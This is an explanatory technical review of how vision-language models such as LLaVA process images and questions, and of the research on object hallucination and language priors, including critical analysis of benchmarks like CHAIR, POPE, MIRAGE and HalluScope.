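# Query-conditioned visual encoding and language-prior hallucination in vision-language models

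## How does a vision-language model answer a question about an image?

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and some text and produces text. Given a photograph of a street and the question "Is there a bicycle in the image?", it returns "yes", "no" or a sentence. Most such models join two neural networks, a vision encoder and a language model like those behind text chatbots. The vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small module called the connector converts them into something the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

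Vision-language models sometimes report objects that are not in the image, such as a fork beside a plate. Researchers call this object hallucination, and a common explanation is that the language model adds the fork because forks usually accompany plates. In most designs, the vision encoder processes the image without using the question. Researchers disagree about whether this design has much to do with hallucination, and about how to reduce hallucination.

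LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is the easiest model to follow from end to end. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) revised it as LLaVA-1.5. Newer models do much better than either version, but LLaVA's design is about as simple as a vision-language model's can be. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents it as the minimal template, and much of the research on hallucination uses LLaVA as a test bed.

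### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5 works on images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder is a CLIP vision transformer, a network trained to match images with their captions. The encoder cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide, giving 24 rows of 24, or 576 in total. It converts each patch's 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, three colours each) into a vector, then passes the vectors through 24 layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from all the others, so the vector for a patch showing a bicycle wheel also contains some information about the street around it. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

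The connector comes next. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix $W$, which multiplied the encoder's features $Z_v$ to give

$$H_v = W Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where $X_v$ is the image and $g$ the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 has two such multiplications with a simple non-linear function in between. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) sets out, 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out. That is also the length of the vectors by which the language model represents words and pieces of words, its "tokens", and the converted image vectors therefore go by the name of visual tokens. For the language model they are 576 more items in the sequence.

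The first LLaVA was trained in two stages. The first stage trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images. The second trained both the connector and the language model on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning, but left the vision encoder unchanged. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

### From visual tokens to an answer

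The language model, Vicuna, receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives 32 layers for the version with 7 billion parameters. The operation that moves information between positions in each layer is attention. For a position $i$ the layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ it may draw on, which is high where the two vectors fit together by a rule that training has set. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and takes a weighted average of what those positions contribute:

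$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $v_j$ is the contribution of position $j$ and $o_i$ is the result at position $i$. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Language models have this mask because they learn by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if they already had access to it. The vision encoder has no causal mask.

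The mask makes the order of the input matter. If the image precedes the question, the question's tokens can draw on the visual tokens, but nothing flows back. The representation of the image is then the same for every question through all 32 layers of the language model, and not only in the encoder. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) traces the route by cutting attention links one group at a time. Cutting the link from the question to the last position, where the answer begins, directly affected the prediction. Cutting the link from the image to the last position made little difference in most tasks. But the probability of the original prediction fell when the question's positions could no longer draw on the image. So the image mostly reaches the answer by way of the question's tokens. (In training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues put the question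 before or after the image at random. With the question in front, the language model can adapt its treatment of the visual tokens, though the tokens that arrive from the encoder are still the same.)

At the last position the model produces one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}(y)}}{\sum_w e^{\text{logit}(w)}} .$$

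If "yes" has a logit of 2, "no" a logit of 1 and everything else is negligible, "yes" gets 73% and "no" 27%. The model can then take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling. With greedy decoding the answer here is always "yes"; with sampling it is "no" about one time in four. The chosen token joins the sequence and the model repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so the probability of a longer answer is a product,

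$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i}),$$

with $x_{<i}$ for the answer's earlier tokens. A wrongly named object early in a description thus becomes part of the evidence for everything after it.

### One encoding for all questions, or one for each

*Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* (Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues, 2024) gives notation for the two designs. A conventional encoder computes $V(I)$ from the image $I$ alone. A query-conditioned encoder computes $V(I \mid Q)$, where $Q$ is the question or instruction (the "query"), so its features for the same image can differ from one query to the next.

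Their example is a street scene with buildings, cars, people and a small blue sign. A user might ask how many people are in the street, or what is written on the sign. Under $V(I)$, the model answers both questions from the same 576 vectors. The sign may fill only two or three patches, and its lettering may be lost because the encoder learned to keep whatever helps match pictures with captions, and few captions quote street signs. Under $V(I \mid Q)$, the second question could shift the features towards the lettering before it is lost. Ways to build this range from changes inside the encoder to modules placed after it.

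Ganz and colleagues argue that a feature sequence of fixed size is likely to drop fine detail. This is plausible, but lack of room isn't the obstacle, at least for a single patch, because the patch has 588 colour values and its vector has 1,024 numbers. If the lettering does survive in $V(I)$, the language model can still pick it out by attention once it has the question. The case for $V(I \mid Q)$ therefore depends on the empirical claim that encoders discard details needed to answer later questions.

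Some detail is lost even earlier, when the image is resized. If a photograph 1,344 pixels wide is shrunk to 336, a sign 80 pixels wide shrinks to 20, and conditioning on the question can't recover the lost detail. Liu and colleagues addressed this loss separately, by cutting a larger image into tiles, encoding each tile on its own and adding a reduced copy of the whole image. They attribute a reduction in hallucination to the higher resolution. On the three versions of POPE, the yes/no benchmark described below, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores rose by at most half a point, from 87.1, 86.2 and 84.5 to 87.5, 86.4 and 85.0.

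### The language prior

If a vision-language model is asked what colour the banana in a photograph is but is not given the photograph, it will still produce a distribution over answers, presumably with "yellow" near the top. The model's language prior is what it would predict from text and learned associations, without evidence from the image. The prediction for an answer $y$ given the image $I$ and question $Q$ is $p(y \mid I, Q)$, and the text-only prediction $p(y \mid Q)$ serves as a measure of the prior.

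Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used an early version of this measure in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They trained a small language model on captions alone, then checked how highly it ranked each object word in a captioning model's output, given the preceding words. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where "fork" was an error, the language model's top guesses for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl. A second model, which predicted objects from the image alone, proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table but not fork, so the error seems to have come from the preceding words rather than the image.

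A model without a prior would be useless, though. The prior supplies grammar and ordinary knowledge, and it helps where the picture is unclear. Suppose that nine in ten photographs with a dining table also contain a chair, and that a murky shape beside the table is twice as likely to turn up in a photograph without a chair as in one with a chair. The odds for a chair are then

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{4.5}{1},$$

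or 82%. "Yes" is the right bet, and it will be wrong in roughly one such photograph in six. Each of those errors will look like a case of the prior overruling the image, and in a sense it is one, but the model has reasoned as well as the evidence allows. If the picture is sharp and plainly shows bare floor around the table, the second factor should be tiny and the prior should hardly count. A model that still answers "yes" has a defect. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, make a similar concession, that priors are "generally useful", while they show "yellow" and "green" gaining on "black" as noise covers a picture of a black banana.

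The text-only prediction $p(y \mid Q)$ also misses associations that depend on the image, because it measures only what the question suggests by itself. In the dining-room case, the table suggests a chair, but the table appears only in the image. The text-only prediction for "Is there a chair?" therefore will not show how strongly a visible table suggests one.

### Counting hallucinations

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define object hallucination as content that is inconsistent with the objects in the image. This definition can cover both false alarms, where the model says an absent object is present, and misses, where it says a present object is absent. The word "hallucination" suggests a false alarm, and only false alarms fit the explanation that the language model adds objects that aren't in the image, such as a fork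 on a plate.

CHAIR, the older of the two standard measures, counts false alarms only. Rohrbach and colleagues built it for captions. They restrict it to the 80 kinds of object annotated in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, and map synonyms onto them ("player" counts as "person"). An object counts as present if either the annotators' outlines or the human-written captions include it. Then

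$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}} .$$

One model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for this single caption is 1. Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately did not count objects that a caption omits, because a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything.

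That choice favors short captions. When Li and colleagues asked the first LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", the share of captions with an absent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and average length rose from 64 to 91 words. InstructBLIP, another model of that year, scored 3.7% and 3.4% on the same two requests, with captions of about eight words. To guard against this bias, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) always asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports CHAIR alongside the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions, so that a model can't improve simply by leaving objects out.

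Li and colleagues proposed POPE, which replaces captions with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The standard set uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about present objects and three about absent ones. Its three versions differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them by chance, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear together with the objects in the image. Each version has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no".

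To see how the scores work, suppose a model takes a smaller test with 50 present and 50 absent objects, and answers "yes" for 36 of the present objects and 3 of the absent ones.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present (50) | 36 correct | 14 misses |
| Object absent (50) | 3 false alarms | 47 correct |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (36 + 47)/100 = 83%. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, 36/39 = 92%. Recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes", 36/50 = 72%. F1, which Li and colleagues treat as the main score, combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$ and comes to 81%. Of the model's 17 errors, 14 are misses. A paper could therefore report a 17% error rate on a hallucination benchmark even though the model invented an object in only 3 of the 50 questions about absent objects.

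These figures are close to real ones. Leng and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5 on the random version, with sampled answers, at 83.29% accuracy, 92.13% precision and 72.80% recall. Over 3,000 questions, that is about 408 misses and 93 false alarms. On the adversarial version, false alarms rise to about 223, but misses don't change because both versions ask the same questions about present objects. Misses still make up almost two thirds of the errors. The drop in score between versions is therefore a better sign of hallucination in the narrow sense than the score itself.

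The decoding rule also affects the score. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues report F1 of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the three versions with greedy decoding, about six points more than the 81.3, 80.1 and 77.6 that Leng and colleagues report with sampling. Different prompts may account for part of the gap. But when a model gives the right answer a 73% probability, sampling will often select a wrong one, and a method that only prevents these sampling errors will appear to fix hallucination.

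Errors can also lean the other way. On POPE, the first LLaVA answered "yes" to between 95% and 99% of Li and colleagues' questions, and nearly all its errors were false "yes" answers. A model that always says "yes" gets 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7, which could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre model. This also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE, that its results depend less on wording than CHAIR's do. Across four phrasings of the POPE question, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, whereas its CHAIR score ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 with the wording of the request, but an F1 so close to the always-"yes" value has little room to move. Their comparison of POPE answers with captions is more convincing. MiniGPT-4, whose answers were more balanced, said "no" to 1,445 objects, and only 5 of those appeared in its captions.

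Some of POPE's official answers are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. In one image, for example, a scooter was labeled "motorcycle", so a model that correctly says there is no motorcycle is scored as missing one. Misses outnumber false alarms for 12 of the 17 models they tested under the original labels, but for only 6 under the corrected ones. Misses by PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model, fall from 340 to 157. Leng and colleagues' 408 misses would presumably fall too, so the share of misses in a POPE score depends partly on how COCO's annotators labeled the images.

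With the old labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has a slightly higher F1 than LLaVA-OneVision (88.8 against 87.9). But it has about 311 false alarms and 61 misses per version, while LLaVA-OneVision has 63 false alarms and 275 misses, so someone worried about invented objects would strongly prefer LLaVA-OneVision. With the corrected labels, LLaVA-OneVision also has the higher F1 (92.8 against 88.2).

Papers still treat the POPE score as a simple count of hallucinations. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, takes higher POPE accuracy to mean fewer hallucinations. The balance between questions about present and absent objects also varies. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) supplements POPE with a set from another image collection that has three absent objects for every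 present one. A model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time on that set.

Neither measure identifies the cause of an error. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) object in *When Prompts Override Vision* that POPE and CHAIR do not distinguish between failures of perception, learned associations between objects, and assumptions introduced by the question. One of their baseball photographs shows a player, a bat and a belt, but no baseball cap. A model may report a cap because it mistook another shape for one, because it learned to associate caps with bats, or because the question asked what logo was on the cap. POPE includes no questions that assume an object is present, and it scores the first two kinds of error the same way.

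## What shows that answers can follow expectation instead of the image?

The problem predates current vision-language models. In the mid-2010s, models that answered questions about photographs often did well using the question alone, because some answers were far more common than others. If most questions beginning "What sport is" have the answer "tennis", a model can learn to answer "tennis" whatever the photograph shows. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal and colleagues balanced the data by pairing similar photographs that require different answers to the same question. A model that ignores the photograph gives the same answer for both, so it can be right about only one.

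Rohrbach and colleagues found a similar problem in captions. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an object that was not in the image, and most of these objects were typical of the scene. For nearly every model, the most common error was naming a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Models also mentioned absent sinks when captioning kitchens and absent laptops when captioning photographs of cats.

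To look for the cause, Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of one captioning model step by step. The full model named an absent object in 10.8% of captions. A version that received only a summary of the whole image, without separate features for its regions, did so in 25.7%. The versions that made more of these errors also made errors closer to the caption-only language model's guesses. The captioner seems to have relied on typical words when it had little visual information. Five versions of one model are weak evidence, but the errors of one version shifted similarly during training, from resembling the language model's guesses to resembling the errors of a model that used only the image.

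Those captioners were small networks trained on COCO captions. A current model recognises ordinary objects far more reliably, but it also contains a language model trained on a large share of the internet, so it has many more expectations that can shape its answers. Researchers now test whether a model is answering from expectation by withholding the image, swapping it for another, or altering it so that the expected answer is wrong.

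### Withholding the image

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The questions covered 20 categories, from medical scans to licence plates and paintings, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged each reply, counting it as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

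The replies were often very specific. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report in the standard format and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. The details also varied between models, which suggests that no single strong expectation produced them. For example, when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

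Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. Taken together, diagnoses of disease outnumbered both "normal" and replies without a diagnosis. But the prompt for this test falsely stated that there was one attachment. Models produced mirages less often in the companies' own chat interfaces than when accessed directly, until the prompt mentioned an attachment there too.

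These results show that a model can fluently describe an image it was never given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models don't express doubt in such cases because ordinary training never supervises their responses to blank or unrelated images. The results are weaker evidence about how a model uses an image it does receive, since a model that hasn't learned to report a missing image might still use a real one well.

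Asadi and colleagues' second measure comes closer to ordinary use, because it takes standard benchmarks and divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} .$$

Across four frontier models and six benchmarks, the average mirage score, which is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them, was between 70% and 80%. One of the benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, consists of university-level questions, and its makers had already filtered out those that text-only models could solve. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without the images, compared with 76.0% with them, which gives a mirage score of 63%.

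However, this ratio overstates the text's contribution because it includes points that random guessing would earn. MMMU-Pro's questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Above that level, GPT-5.1 gained 22.9 points from the text and another 28.1 from the images, so the text's share falls to 45%. The overstatement is larger on yes/no benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%.

Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. Their counts for a related analysis conflict with this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (MicroVQA) without the images, or 32.1%, compared with 68.8% with them. The images therefore added 36.7 percentage points, more than the model scored without them. The counts may come from a different run.

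Some of the text-only accuracy probably comes from the tests themselves rather than from knowledge of the world. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark in training. Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat every frontier model they compared and exceeded the average score of radiologists by more than 10%. The model never received the X-rays, so the wording of the questions and options must reveal many of the answers.

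GPT-5.1 also did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that models work differently when they assume an image exists, drawing on cues they don't use when guessing openly. That's possible, but the two prompts also differ in wording and in the output requested, and the comparison involves only one model.

Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Luck accounts for much of the reduction, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions. They then tested the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

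On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell only from 76.0% to 67.1%. The filter kept only questions that all three models had answered wrongly from the text alone, so GPT-5.1 must have used the images for most of them. On the microscope questions it fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. A model scores below chance when something steers it towards wrong answers, and here that was probably the text, since it had already misled all three models on these questions. GPT-5.1 therefore seems to use some kinds of images well, but with others it stays close to the answer it would have given without them.

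### Swapping the image

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. For example, it may guess that a banana is yellow when it has no image, but rely on the image when one is provided. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the image contributed to it. Replacing the image with one that has a different correct answer is more informative, because an answer that depends on the image should then change.

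Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, applied this test to yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They took each question that a system had answered correctly and asked it again with two X-rays from other patients, one for which the correct answer was the same and one for which it was the opposite. A system that read every X-ray correctly would change none of its answers in the first case and all of them in the second.

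| System | Answers changed, same correct answer | Answers changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed, so the image affected its answers but did not make them follow the correct one. The other three vision-language models clearly used the X-rays, yet they kept about half of the answers that had been correct but no longer were.

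Many of the answers that Gemma kept must come from X-rays that are hard to tell apart, rather than from the language prior, because the image-only classifier kept 40.5% of its answers in the same situation. The classifier applies a simple statistical model for each finding to the features of a medical vision encoder. It has no language model and never receives the question as text. Gemma kept 46.4% of its answers, and the gap of about six points is a better guide to what the language model might contribute than the full figure.

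The usual accuracy score hides these differences. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on all 2,548 questions, ahead of Mistral (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med (47.9%). It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, because it said "yes" to nearly everything. On the questions that needed the image, with "yes" and "no" cases weighted equally, Gemma scored 63.4% and the text-only model scored 53.0%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

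Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the X-rays, and their models behaved less uniformly than those in Asadi and colleagues' test. Without an image, Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL still answered and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. When given a photograph of a cat instead, Gemma usually replied that the image showed no chest. With the cat or random noise in place of the X-ray, all three models that used the image answered "no" whenever they gave an answer. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, had leaned towards disease when asked for a diagnosis, so a model's default answer seems to depend on how the question is asked as well as on what the model has learned about the subject.

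### Reports in the prompt and reports as output

In a hospital, a model may be given more text than a short question. *ModaLens* (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 chest X-ray cases, with and without the radiologist's written report in the prompt. It swapped each X-ray for one from another study, usually of the same patient, and counted how often the answers changed. They changed less often with the report. Blocking the model's access to the report from its early layers onward made the answers more sensitive to the swap again, so the report itself had made them less sensitive.

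Relying on the report may be sensible, since a radiologist's reading is probably more accurate than MedGemma's. But a user might mistake the model's answer for a second opinion on the X-ray when it mostly repeats the report.

To test report writing, *RadMatch* (2026) compares current models' output with a fixed template that describes a normal scan. The template is the same for every patient, so it reflects expectation alone. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from emergency and hospital patients, the template had 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model, CheXagent-2 3B, had 2.08. Across three datasets, only 6 of 30 combinations of model and dataset did reliably better than the template.

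On chest CT scans, only two models beat the template, both on the same dataset. The CT models found at most 38% of the significant findings and added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report. A fluent, detailed report is therefore weak evidence that the model extracted much from the image. These results don't show that the models ignored the scans, because a model that uses the scan but misreads it can also lose to a template.

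### Images that contradict common knowledge

When an image shows what people would expect, a model can answer correctly by looking or by guessing. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by altering familiar things, adding a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and then asking neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?". Earlier tests of this kind had often put the false expectation into the question, so it was unclear whether the wording or the image caused the error.

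Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini each answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but their average accuracy on the main test was 17.05%.

| Subject | Alteration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Logos | Stripes, circles or similar parts changed | 6.13% |
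| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | About half altered to reverse the answer | 50.87% |

The average would be 11.4% without the illusions, which raise it because they call for a yes or a no and half of the images are originals. The errors also went in a consistent direction. On the altered images, 75.70% of answers matched the expected answer that Vo and colleagues had written down in advance, such as four legs for a puma.

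A model could get a perfect score on the original images without counting, by remembering that pumas have four legs, so that score doesn't rule out poor counting. The errors on the altered images are better evidence that the models aren't simply bad at counting. A model that tries to count five legs and fails should sometimes say three or six, but these models nearly always said four. They also failed when they didn't have to produce a number. On questions about the altered images such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were right 25.11% of the time.

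Still, poor vision contributes. Accuracy was 0.44% for car logos, which are small, and 17.57% for shoe logos, which are larger. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. They conclude that the background prompts the expected answer. But the share of other wrong answers also rose, from roughly a tenth to at least a quarter. With fewer cues to the usual number, the models apparently relied more on counting, and often miscounted. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the images are hard for humans too.

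Vo and colleagues invented the grids for the test, so no model could have read about them. The number of dots or marks in each cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell, which the question asks about. In 43.45% of cases, the models gave the number that would fit the pattern. This complicates the idea of a language prior, because the expectation comes from the rest of the image and a text-only prediction would not reveal it.

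On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models wrote longer chains of reasoning, then fell as the chains grew even longer. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference. Access to image-cropping and other tools raised o4-mini's accuracy from 23.18% to 25.08%, but it used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions. Two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% accuracy and gave the expected answer about half as often as the five main models.

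Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. All of these models are from 2025, so 17% is not the score of today's best systems. A newer study, *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026), finds the same kind of error in two open, non-frontier models, Qwen3-VL-32B and the older LLaVA-1.6-34B.

Chen and colleagues' study is useful mainly because it measures the model's expectation directly. Their benchmark has 300 pairs of images, each with one ordinary image and one strange one, such as a dog with one head and a dog with two. Both images come with the same question and possible answers, much like the balanced pairs of 2016. The researchers first score the answers without any image to find which one the model prefers, then check whether its wrong answers about the strange image match that preference.

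In most of the 14 categories, especially counting and relations between objects, the model's wrong answers tended to match the answer it preferred when given only the text. That preferred answer was also usually the correct one for the ordinary image. This makes the language-prior explanation much more specific, because the text-only answer can be used to predict which mistake the model is likely to make. The result is stronger evidence for the four-option questions than for the yes/no versions, where the only possible wrong answer will often match the preference by chance.

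Because the same preference points to the right answer for the ordinary image, Chen and colleagues correct for it selectively.

### Plausible objects and false presuppositions

Six-legged dogs and four-striped logos are rare in practice. HalluScope, the benchmark that Khayatan and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses ordinary COCO photographs and asks about ordinary objects. It has 3,000 images in each of two subsets, and four questions for each image. For the baseball photograph mentioned earlier, they are:

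- "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" The bat is present, so this tests basic recognition.
- "Is a statue present in the image?" The statue is absent and has nothing to do with the scene.
- "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" The cap is absent but would fit the scene.
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" This question presupposes the absent cap, and the model should point out the mistake.

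The plausible object comes from a calculation. Khayatan and colleagues count how often objects appear together across the images and compute the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair,

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} ,$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of images that contain object $a$ and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both. Suppose that caps appear in 2% of images, bats in 4%, and both together in 1%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.08%, so the pair is 12.5 times as common as chance would predict and its PMI is high. A person appears with almost everything, but mostly because people are common, and dividing by $p(a)\,p(b)$ corrects for that.

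For each candidate, the method adds up its PMI with every object in the image, then picks the highest-scoring candidate that is absent. In the baseball photograph, the top candidates were a baseball player, a baseball cap and a pitcher's mound, and the cap was the first of these confirmed absent by the checks. The tenth candidate was a power outlet. PMI can give rare objects high scores based on a few joint appearances, so not every "plausible" object will seem plausible to a person.

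These are the scores on the subset that takes its objects from COCO's labels:

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False presupposition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
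| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied the presence of absent objects 91.1% of the time when they were unrelated, but only 54.6% of the time when they were plausible. It almost never objected to a question about something that wasn't there. Qwen2.5-VL showed the same pattern much more weakly. Newer models aren't consistently better, since InternVL3.5 did worse with plausible objects than the older Qwen2-VL.

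Khayatan and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations in modern models come from the text of the question and from learned associations, while vision is usually good enough. They argue that the models can recognise what is present and rule out what is absent, because scores on the first two questions stay above 85%. The one exception is Molmo's 76.5% on unrelated absent objects in the second subset, whose objects come from an automatic detector. If the argument holds, the fall from the second question to the third would measure the effect of association, and the further fall to the fourth would measure the effect of the presupposition. Both comparisons need checking, because the questions also differ in other ways.

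The first three questions offer "no" as one of two obvious answers, but the fourth, "What logo appears on the cap?", asks for the name of a logo. To answer correctly, the model has to correct the question's premise instead of naming one. Another language model then judges whether it did. A low score could mean that the model represents the cap incorrectly, or only that it rarely contradicts the user.

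The scores show that poor vision is not the main problem here. All four questions concern the same image, so the columns can be compared. LLaVA denied the plausible object in 54.6% of images but rejected the presupposition in only 6.3%. In at least 48.3% of images, then, it said the object was absent when asked directly but accepted the object's presence when the question presupposed it. For Qwen2.5-VL the figure is at least 16.7%. Some of the direct denials may have been lucky guesses, but guessing is unlikely to explain nearly half of all images. Khayatan and colleagues also raised LLaVA's rejection rate above 80% by further training its language model. That would be surprising if LLaVA had been unable to tell that the objects were absent, and it suggests that LLaVA mostly had not learned to reject false presuppositions.

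The evidence about plausible objects is weaker, partly because of how objects were labeled. Grounding DINO, a detection model, searched each image for the candidate object, and the object was labeled absent if the detector found nothing. When the detector was unsure, a vision-language model decided. Labeling mistakes are more likely for plausible objects than for unrelated ones, because a baseball photograph might well contain a cap that the detector missed but is very unlikely to contain a statue. A model that correctly reports the missed cap gets a lower score.

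A rough calculation limits how much this could matter. Let $e$ be the share of supposedly absent plausible objects that are really present. If a model recognised plausible objects just as well as others, it would score about

$$(1-e)\,r + e\,(1-p)$$

on the third question, where $r$ is its score for unrelated absent objects and $p$ its score for present ones. Qwen2-VL's 86.8% would fit this formula if $e$ were about 12%. That is far above the 1.7% that Neuhaus and Hein found for POPE's "no" labels. But if it were true, wrong labels alone could explain Qwen2-VL's whole drop on plausible objects.

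Wrong labels could not explain LLaVA's low score. With 12% of the labels wrong, LLaVA should have scored about 80%, but it scored 54.6%. InternVL3.5 should have scored about 83%, but it scored 64.9%. Qwen2.5-VL scored only about four or five points below its predicted score, so the evidence that it relies on association is slight.

The formula also makes the doubtful assumption that plausible objects are as easy to recognise as unrelated ones. A batter usually wears a helmet, which looks like a cap, while nothing at a baseball game looks much like a statue. Plausible objects also tend to be ones that could be small or half hidden in the scene, so a model has to search more carefully to rule them out. A model with mediocre vision and no associations might therefore do worse on the third question than on the second. Where the image is unclear, "yes" may also be the better guess, as with the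 chair beside the dining table.

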